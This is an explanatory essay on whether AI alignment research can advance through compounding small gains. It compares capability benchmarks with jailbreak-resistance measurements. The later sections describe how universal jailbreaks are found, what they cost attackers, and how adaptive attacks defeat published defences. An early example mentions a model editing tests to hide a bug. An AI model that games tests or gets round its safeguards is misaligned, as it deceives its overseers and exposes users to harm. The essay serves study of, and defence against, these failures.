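# Can Alignment Progress Compound Through Small Gains, as Capability Progress Did?

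## What would it mean for alignment progress to compound?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. A much larger research effort goes into making those systems more capable, for example at writing programs or proving theorems. That larger effort has advanced mostly in small steps. Researchers change something in how a model learns, test the model on a benchmark that their competitors also use, and keep the change if the score rises, even by a fraction of a point. This method is called the common task framework. After enough such steps, the models are very different from the ones the field began with.

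Sources disagree about whether alignment can advance in the same way. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) predicts that progress will come from many rounds of experiments, and rejects the idea that alignment lacks only one clever insight. Wentworth (2025), in *so you want to make marginal progress*, argues that while a field's central problem remains unsolved, most small contributions to it will turn out to be worthless. The two sides mean partly different things by "progress."

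A capability is something a model can do, such as solving school algebra problems, and how well it does it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A coding model that could fix a bug but instead edits the test to hide it has the capability but lacks the alignment. Not everyone in the field would define alignment so broadly. Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* includes a dialogue in which Bob asks Alice, an alignment researcher, whether her goal is to stop people from tricking models into misbehaving. She answers that some people would call that alignment, but she would not.

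A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as a thousand algebra problems with an answer key. A metric is the number people use to judge progress, which for the algebra test might be the share of problems a model gets wrong. Hill-climbing means repeatedly trying changes and keeping those that raise a score. For example, a team might train a model on ten different mixtures of data, keep the mixture with the best score and start the next round from there.

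In some fields, researchers trust their metric so much that they hardly distinguish it from the goal. Marks gives the example of researchers who design language model architectures. They try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If perplexity falls for the same computing budget, they agree that something has improved, whereas Alice has no comparable metric to show Bob.

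### Three claims in one word

In finance, interest compounds when it stays in the account, adds to the sum already there, and then earns interest itself. Similarly, research progress compounds if gains last, combine, and make later gains easier to get. Some of these conditions can hold without the others.

Accumulation is the claim that gains last, so that the best result so far keeps improving. One can test it by running old and new models on the same benchmark and checking whether the results keep improving. New models that repeat failures their predecessors had overcome would count against it. Some alignment failures, unlike failures at algebra, involve an opponent. If a safeguard stopped last year's attacks but does nothing against this year's, the gain is lost, even if the safeguard still stops the old attacks. Developers replace their models often, so the gain that needs to last is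 usually a method that works on each new model with little extra work. If every new model needs a new investigation and a new repair, very little has accumulated.

Stacking is the claim that separate improvements still help when combined. An experiment can test this fairly directly. Suppose two changes each remove 2% of a model's errors when tried separately. If they act independently, the two together leave 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, of the errors. If together they leave 98%, they were fixing the same errors, and if they leave more than that, they interfere with each other. In alignment, the interference may well show up on a different metric from the one under study. For example, a change that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests can also make it refuse innocent ones, and a team that tracks only the dangerous requests will miss this.

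Wentworth argues against small contributions because he doubts they will stack. In his parable, friends plan a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps existed. While Alice works out the main route, another friend plans a stretch along the coast, from Monterey to San Luis Obispo. Alice then settles on an inland highway, which makes the coastal plan useless. The friends can still use work that would fit almost any main route, such as buying snacks or finding the way to the hotel from each of the few mountain passes north of Los Angeles. On this view, a small gain in alignment has to fit whatever eventually solves the main problem, and nobody yet knows what that will be.

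Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on Wentworth's post that many fields do not work this way. In medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess, most work makes one component slightly better without disturbing the others, and in AI capability research the components "interact mostly multiplicatively", which is the 0.98 × 0.98 pattern. Wentworth answered that in these fields somebody has already solved the hard central problem, and only small pieces remain. So the crux is whether alignment still has a central problem whose solution will overturn the work done before it. The combining experiment can largely settle this for the failures of present models, but not for systems that nobody has built yet, which worry Wentworth most.

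Gains can also add up without stacking in the strict sense. A commenter on Marks's post contrasted capability research, where tricks worth a percentage point or two accumulate on the same test, with alignment auditing, the practice of investigating a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. The commenter suspected that in auditing, one technique may solve one part of the problem outright while another covers a different part. Covering more parts would be real progress, but a single average score would describe it badly.

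Progress accelerates when gains make further gains larger or easier to find. The usual reason to expect this is better instruments. Another commenter under Wentworth's post suggested that the most important invention in the history of medicine was a better magnifying glass. In AI, the systems being built can also be the instruments. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a capabilities feedback loop, in which more capable systems help build still more capable ones, and a safety feedback loop, in which safe access to such systems makes people better able to handle the next ones. He fears that the capabilities loop will run at full speed while safety work is still limited by slow, scarce human labor.

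Evidence for acceleration has to include the research time and computing that each gain required. The claim holds up if each further cut of, say, a tenth in the error rate takes less of either than the last one did, and fails if the requirement stays flat or rises. The shape of a curve on a chart is a much weaker guide than it looks. According to *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, benchmark scores can rank models loosely but are unreliable grounds for saying that progress has slowed or jumped, since a ten-point gain may mean something different near the bottom of the scale than near the top. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two graphs of AI progress. A composite index of capability climbs steadily and gently, while the length of the tasks models can complete curves sharply upward, so the choice of graph can support either a claim of acceleration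 or a denial of it.

A real speed-up in alignment research might not come from its own earlier progress. If researchers work faster because their coding assistants have improved, the gain comes from progress in capabilities. That gain is welcome, but alignment research would stop accelerating if the assistants stopped improving, and it does nothing to close a gap with capability research that uses the same assistants.

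### Fifty small changes

Suppose a model gives bad answers to 20% of the questions on a test, and researchers find fifty changes that each remove 2% of the remaining errors. The first change only lowers the error rate from 20% to 19.6%. But all fifty together leave 0.98^50, or about 36%, of the original errors, which lowers the error rate to about 7.3%.

Half of the changes might fail to accumulate, because nobody carries them over to a new model or because attackers learn to get round them. The other twenty-five would then leave 0.98^25, or about 60%, of the errors, and the rate would fall only to about 12%. A failure to stack can be worse. If all fifty changes repair the same errors, the rate falls to 19.6% after the first one and stays there, however many papers report a 2% improvement.

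This arithmetic does not yet include any acceleration. The gains shrink in percentage points, from 0.4 for the first change to about 0.15 for the fiftieth. Progress would accelerate if each change removed a share of the remaining errors 2% larger than the share before it (2%, then 2.04%, and so on). Fifty changes would then bring the error rate down to about 3.6%. Progress would also accelerate if each change still removed 2% of the remaining errors but took less time to find. If the first took a month and each later one took 2% less time than the one before, all fifty would take about 32 months rather than 50.

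The example assumes that the researchers can tell which changes work. A test of 1,000 questions measures an error rate of 20% only to within about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a first step of 0.4 points would be too small to detect. A team relying only on that test would discard good changes and keep useless ones.

### A better score and a better model

Goodhart's law is a more stubborn difficulty than noise, which a longer test reduces. The law says that once people start working to raise a number, it stops being a good guide to what they wanted. Charles Goodhart, an economist and adviser at the Bank of England, made the original remark about economic statistics in 1975. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes the popular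 wording from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on the law a year earlier.

Simple algebra shows why hill-climbing is subject to Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Choosing the candidate with the highest M therefore selects partly for high G and partly for high ξ. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball club that drafts players on height alone. The club will get players who are better than average, but probably not the best ones.

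How much harm this does depends on how the discrepancy is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the law is weak, meaning the score exaggerates the improvement but some of it is real. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal itself, then among the top candidates, higher scores go with worse results. A team in that position would do harm by continuing to raise the score, and it couldn't see the problem on its own chart.

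*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information. An automatic scorer may then learn to reward length. A model trained against that scorer writes longer and longer answers, which raises its score without helping readers any more.

A better score is evidence of a better model, but there are other possible explanations. The model may have seen the test questions during training, which Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. Or the skill may be real but limited to questions that look like the test. The standard precaution is a held-out benchmark, a test that the people improving a method never see. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses one alongside the benchmarks it optimises for, and adds capability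 benchmarks to catch any method that improves behaviour by making the model generally worse. If the held-out score rises along with the visible one, a better model becomes the more likely explanation, though not a certain one, since both tests may miss the same problems.

Metrics may still be useful despite these problems. Marks concedes that a determined researcher could game perplexity, but observes that this doesn't seem to matter very much in practice. He strongly agrees with one of his critics that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, but the two disagree about whether anyone has a good metric to offer for alignment.

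### Problems with an answer key

The best candidates are failures that researchers can define in advance and count. Jailbreak resistance is a model's ability to withstand prompts written to get around its safeguards and extract harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Truthfulness is whether a model's statements are true, including on subjects where a false belief is popular or where the model should admit that it does not know. Refusal precision means declining harmful requests without declining harmless ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a computer process.

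In each case someone can write the test items and know beforehand what a good response would be. By contrast, eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which Chen and colleagues set apart as hard to supervise, means getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the report. For example, a model might notice a flaw in a chemical plant design that is too subtle for any engineer to find, and approve the design anyway. A benchmark for this would need an answer key, but people can't write one for the cases that matter. Researchers can plant a known flaw and see whether the model reports it, but for now experts have to judge whether success there carries over to unknown flaws.

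## How did small gains in capability add up?

The common task framework began as an answer to a funding crisis. In the 1960s John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded American funders to give up on machine translation and speech recognition, both of which computers now handle routinely. A committee he chaired ended government funding for machine translation in 1966. Three years later he published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures. Pierce thought a machine could take general dictation only if it knew language about as well as a native speaker, so the engineers should wait for the science. Wentworth's argument against small contributions to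 alignment is much like Pierce's.

Liberman's 2010 obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, describes how the field recovered. Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 to work on speech recognition, and his group compared rival algorithms on stable datasets with a fixed, automatic score. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and made whole research groups compete on the same task. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

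### How the framework works

A project starts with a written task, such as turning recorded speech into text, and an evaluation plan that researchers help to draft. The organisers release data for building systems and more data for checking them during development, but keep a final test set hidden. They also publish the scoring program, which in the DARPA projects came from NIST, the US standards institute. At intervals they test every team's system on hidden data and compare the scores in public. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, adds that teams had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to each other when the results came out. Every team could then be using a technique that one group had discovered by the next round.

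The hidden test set helps keep honest researchers from mistaking a lucky result for a better method. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained the same network 1,000 times on a noisy curve, changing only its random starting values. All the copies fitted the training data about equally well. On a wider stretch of the curve, most of which was not in the training data, their errors ranged from about 29 to 185 and averaged 67. A team that scored its own work could keep retraining and publish only the run with the lowest error.

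Once the scoring program was public, researchers who had grumbled about two official tests a year began testing themselves every hour, Liberman recalls. Over thirty years, he saw error rates in many tasks fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a floor, which depended on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the progress came from small improvements, and researchers celebrated a gain of 1%. Such gains accumulate, but they don't come faster over time.

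In the obituary Liberman goes further and says that speech recognition and machine translation became workable without any major breakthroughs. He belonged to the community he describes, and he reports the steady yearly decline as general experience, without fitting a curve to data. The online magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, previews a later history by Liberman and Wayne that also credits larger data sets and rapidly growing computing power. The small improvements were therefore not the only cause, and the obituary gives no way to tell how much the other factors contributed.

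The method spread regardless. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, note that few face recognition algorithms had results on a common database before a US government programme created one in 1993. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs from 2009, provided a common database for object recognition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed ImageNet score halved every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe the method's use in the natural sciences, where two researchers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that had beaten all earlier methods in a long-running contest to predict protein structures.

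Raji and colleagues think the framework was applied too broadly. It suited narrow, practical tasks such as transcription, where researchers can check that the test resembles the task. But ImageNet came to be treated as a test of visual understanding in general, which no finite set of photographs can represent. Alignment is at least as broad a concept as visual understanding, so a single "alignment score" would be open to the same objection.

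### Why loss is an unusually good metric

Researchers could measure language models with a number that had fewer of these problems. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. The penalty for each piece is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of 1% gives about 6.6 bits. The average penalty is the model's loss, and perplexity, Marks's example of a trusted metric, is the same quantity on another scale.

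Loss is easy to measure because any passage of text already contains the correct answers, and nobody has to write questions or mark responses. Every word adds a graded measurement, so a long text can reveal improvements far too small to show up in a thousand right-or-wrong questions. Loss is also hard to game on text the model has never seen, because overconfidence brings a severe penalty for mistakes and hedging brings a small penalty on every word.

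Loss also roughly predicts other abilities. A model has to learn something about cooking, mathematics or law to continue a recipe, a proof or a court judgment well. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing for training, and exam results improve as it falls. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that ten times more training compute raised the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The link between loss and ability is looser for any single change to a model. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) treats a lower loss as informative but insufficient, and keeps a change only if the relevant language abilities improve too.

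### Six weeks of hill-climbing

A contest that OpenAI opened in March 2026 left an unusually complete record of many people trying to lower one loss. Entrants had to train the best language model they could fit in 16 megabytes, in under ten minutes on eight high-end chips. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) reviewed 1,810 submissions in *Parameter Golf*. The score was bits per byte, the total penalty divided by the length of the text, which allows fair comparison of models that split text into pieces of different sizes. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, or 13.6%, although single techniques rarely lowered it by more than 1%. Fifteen successive reductions of 1% would be enough to produce that drop.

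Not all of this improvement came from better modelling. One early gain of 0.032 came from letting the unchanged model see more of the preceding text when it was scored. The scores also needed checking. Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 entries with implausibly low scores because they suspected that test text had leaked into them.

Progress also slowed. The best score fell by about 0.10 in the first five days, by 0.06 over the next thirty and by 0.007 in the last eight, so daily progress was more than twenty times slower at the end than at the start. The early entrants were correcting a deliberately naive starting model, while later ones had to find new ideas.

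Most techniques looked good when Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared all entries with and without each one. But among the 429 strongest entries, nearly all of those advantages shrank to about zero. Entries that used one popular technique tended to use others too, so each technique's apparent advantage included gains from the others. The clearest exception was the decades-old technique of blending the network's predictions with a simple table of which short sequences tend to follow which. Its advantage was still 0.08. The comparison can't show that the other techniques were useless, because so many strong entries used the most popular ones that there were few without them to compare. But it is a good reason not to add up the gains that people report for their own techniques.

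### More computing, and a few large changes

The contest held computing power fixed. In the wider field, computing power has grown vastly, and most studies attribute more of the progress to that growth than to better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that, every eight or nine months, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Even so, it attributes 60–95% of the performance gains to growth in computing power and only 5–40% to algorithms.

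Mertens and colleagues find a more lopsided split between compute and algorithms in 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, training compute explains 80–90% of performance. Algorithmic progress shared across the field was worth a factor of 7.5, while the compute behind the best model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. The latter figure probably overstates that growth, because it compares GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, although the much stronger GPT-4 was already available. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs grow about 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 2–6× a year. On those figures, algorithms would account for roughly 30% to just over half of the combined growth.

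That still leaves open whether the algorithmic part consisted of many small changes or a few big ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern language model, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function, the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, had reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word order had reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and changes to how the network keeps its internal numbers in a stable range had reduced it by a factor of up to 1.87. Changing the schedule for adjusting the learning rate had almost no effect.

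They then tested whether the separate gains multiplied when combined. If so, reverting four components together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. For all the changes since the LSTM, the type of network that dominated before 2017, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9, or about three doublings of efficiency instead of nearly four and a half. A different analysis of the same training runs gives factors of 2.7 and 5.9. Both analyses show a shortfall, but its size is uncertain.

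Removing one part from a finely adjusted system exaggerates what that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a Model T engine, which may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits. Greenblatt's remark that components in AI research interact "mostly multiplicatively" therefore seems too optimistic, at least for these components. Their gains did combine, but the total was smaller than multiplying them would predict. We should likewise expect fifty alignment improvements of 2% each to remove less than the 64% of errors they would remove if they multiplied fully.

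Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, which is 11.7 doublings, and two changes account for 10.3 of them. The first was the move in 2017 from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The second was the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 77-fold with the computing power available in 2017 and roughly 350-fold with that available in 2023, so some of what looks like a steady series of inventions was the transformer's advantage growing with computing power.

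These numbers depend on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the key slope by a quarter, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000, though the two big changes always accounted for most of it. Ho and colleagues found a total about 6.5 times as large. Better data or many small innovations could explain that gap. Even if small innovations explained all of it, they would make up less than 30% of the doublings.

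This evidence doesn't cover what developers do after the initial training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Small improvements did contribute to capabilities, but much of the progress came from more computing power and a couple of new designs. This undercuts the simplest account, in which capability research advanced one small step after another. Shared metrics may have helped researchers recognise those designs as much as they helped them accumulate small improvements, because a lower loss with the same amount of computing power is hard to dispute.

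### Is the pace increasing?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best conventional models gained about 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained about 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024. By June 2026, thirteen reasoning models had each set a new record, typically beating the previous one by about two points, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the scores.

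The pace increased with the arrival of a new kind of model, and the trend has been linear since then. If training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year over that period, each further point takes more compute than the last, although a point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Matching earlier performance takes less compute over time. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. But for most of this history, further progress has required increasing amounts of compute.

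AI systems that do AI research could change that, through the feedback loop Carlsmith describes. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures measure how much work researchers can hand over, not how fast models improve. If experiments have to wait for chips, finishing the coding sooner may save little time.

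Google DeepMind's experience fits that worry. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model beat the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the help arrived very recently, or if it kept progress on a trend that would otherwise have flattened.

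The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, an independent evaluator that gained access to Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. That would be compounding, with better models helping to produce further improvements, though only at one company and over about a year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up too. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is easiest to tell whether a change has worked.

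## Has resistance to jailbreaks improved steadily?

Jailbreak resistance is one of the easier parts of alignment to measure, and the best-defended models became much harder to jailbreak between 2024 and 2026. But some models released in 2026 are still easy to jailbreak, and the measurements are too few and too different to show a steady rise in resistance. Attackers also keep improving, which is part of the problem.

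### Three ways to measure resistance

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer when a tester runs a fixed set of attacks. The test is easy to run, and a developer can repeat it after every change, which suits hill-climbing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, object that the rate leaves out a lot. An attack may work on one run and fail on the next, and two attacks with the same success rate may exploit different weaknesses that need different repairs. The rate also doesn't cover attacks outside the set.

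The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which is a reusable way of making a model comply with most harmful requests in a domain. Experts can invent new attacks, so the test comes closer to what a determined attacker would do. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) calls the measure "a pretty rough metric". The time depends on who the expert is, what they already know and how lucky they are. The same person also can't repeat the test fairly, because they have already found a jailbreak.

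FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's software. These estimates can be used to compare companies, but only on attacks the software can build. The estimate also multiplies the number of attempts by the price of using the model, so a price cut would make a model look less secure even if its safeguards stayed the same.

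### Ten minutes, then seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as safety training and real-time monitoring of conversations, and to greater efforts by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

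The effort required rose roughly fortyfold, but the expert still succeeded. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend almost as much on the type of request as on the model's generation. Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a thirtyfold difference. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and found only a weak link with the models' general ability.

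Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are harder to defend because users can easily remove the trained-in refusals and switch off any monitoring. According to the summary of Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded. A jailbreak shared online therefore keeps working on those copies indefinitely, and developers can fix the weakness only in the next model.

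The figures from 2026 don't continue the rise. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed those specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

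Search times vary too much for 10 minutes, 7 hours and 6 hours to establish a leap followed by a stall. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, and two systems are equally hard to break. The chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is then 1/(1 + r). For the 42-fold jump from 10 minutes to 7 hours, that chance is about 2%. The jump therefore probably reflects better safeguards, although AISI chose that pair as an example of progress, which made a large ratio more likely. The fall from 7 hours to 6 means almost nothing, because equally secure systems would produce a fall at least that large 46% of the time.

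The conditions changed too. The first two tests concerned biology and the third concerned cybersecurity, so six hours could be a large improvement on what earlier models managed in that domain. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI read the monitoring system's reasoning and see live which messages it flagged. Ordinary attackers can't see either, and this access probably shortened the search.

### The price of a jailbreak

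In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four companies in the same way. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They randomly drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

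To save money, they tested in stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. They then tried the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of them. An AI model graded the answers. In a check against 600 answers that people had labelled, it missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as jailbreaks, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

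| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last column mixes two kinds of number. The $58 is an average, the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would succeed, and the bound is what it would cost to find a jailbreak at that rate. The bound depends on how much FAR.AI tested, so a far more secure model could get the same figure. Timm and colleagues also estimated costs for all four models using a single method. In the median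 domain, a universal jailbreak cost $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with a lower bound of $14,200 for the other two models. The gap is still at least 87-fold for Grok and 36-fold for Gemini.

The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. These cost more to run, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. For example, the toolkit found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although AISI's experts had needed only six hours to develop one. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference.

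Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that a clean result doesn't certify a model as secure, and that the dollar figures are based on an attacker with FAR.AI's tools.

Different testers can get very different results. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models. In the same month, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had obtained biological weapon information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. An attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks and questions the tester chooses, so figures like these shouldn't be compared directly.

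The leaderboard includes one informative comparison between successive models, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Ten of the hand-built attacks were universal for biology against the older model, and none were against the newer one. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more, so its developer had blocked these attacks in biology without making the model more secure overall.

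### Did steady investment produce the best safeguards?

In its announcement, FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to "more than a year of steady investment" in layered defences. The timing is consistent with this. Anthropic introduced classifiers, separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own layered defences in July 2025. AISI reached a similar conclusion about effort from its own tests.

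But the leaderboard has no data on what any company spent, or when. It covers only two well-defended companies and two poorly defended ones, which is too few to separate the effect of steady investment from other differences, such as how many false refusals a company will accept for better security. Progress over a year of work also needn't come from small gains. Adding the first classifier was a single large change, and it may have achieved more than all the later adjustments.

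OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's account of how it tested the model, describes the adjustments in more detail. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best one let the model complete 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, the figure fell to 10%, and after further repairs it fell to 0%. These successive improvements are a form of hill-climbing, but OpenAI designed the last repairs knowing about this attack, so the 0% is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop attacks it had not yet found.

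Layered defences also test whether small gains compound. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. In practice, attackers look for inputs that every layer misses. OpenAI tries to prevent shared failures by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

The card's figures for the monitoring system suggest that its two checks still miss some of the same cases. In biology, the system caught 87.7% of high-risk test cases by reading the prompt and 89.7% by reading the model's output. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 1.3% of cases, but the overall miss rate was 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the same calculation gives 5.1%, and the actual rate was 19.4%. If the overall figure counts whatever either check catches, reading the prompt as well as the output helped noticeably in biology but hardly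 at all in cybersecurity.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers working on image recognition met this problem years earlier. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a frog for a truck. Many groups published defences, and others soon broke them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the information that attackers normally use to search for a weakness, but left the weakness in place. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

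Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they studied, although the inventors had tried to test each one against attacks tailored to it. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as instructive cases, so this isn't a failure rate for the whole field. Croce and Hein (2020) come closer to a field-wide rate in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness*, which introduced AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and all but one proved less robust than its inventors had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

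AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, the field's standard leaderboard. Its best-known task uses small colour photographs and allows an attacker to change each pixel only slightly. Without an attack, the best classifiers get more than 99% of these photographs right. Accuracy under attack rose from 44% for a model published in 2018 to about 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The gains accumulated, mostly through better versions of one method, which trains a model on images that have already been attacked. But they slowed, from 22 points in the first two years to about 8 in the next four.

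This progress depended on a strong shared test and a narrow definition of an attack. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the pixel limit, because an attacker can write anything. Early results for language models look much like those for images. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

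### How a score can rise while security does not

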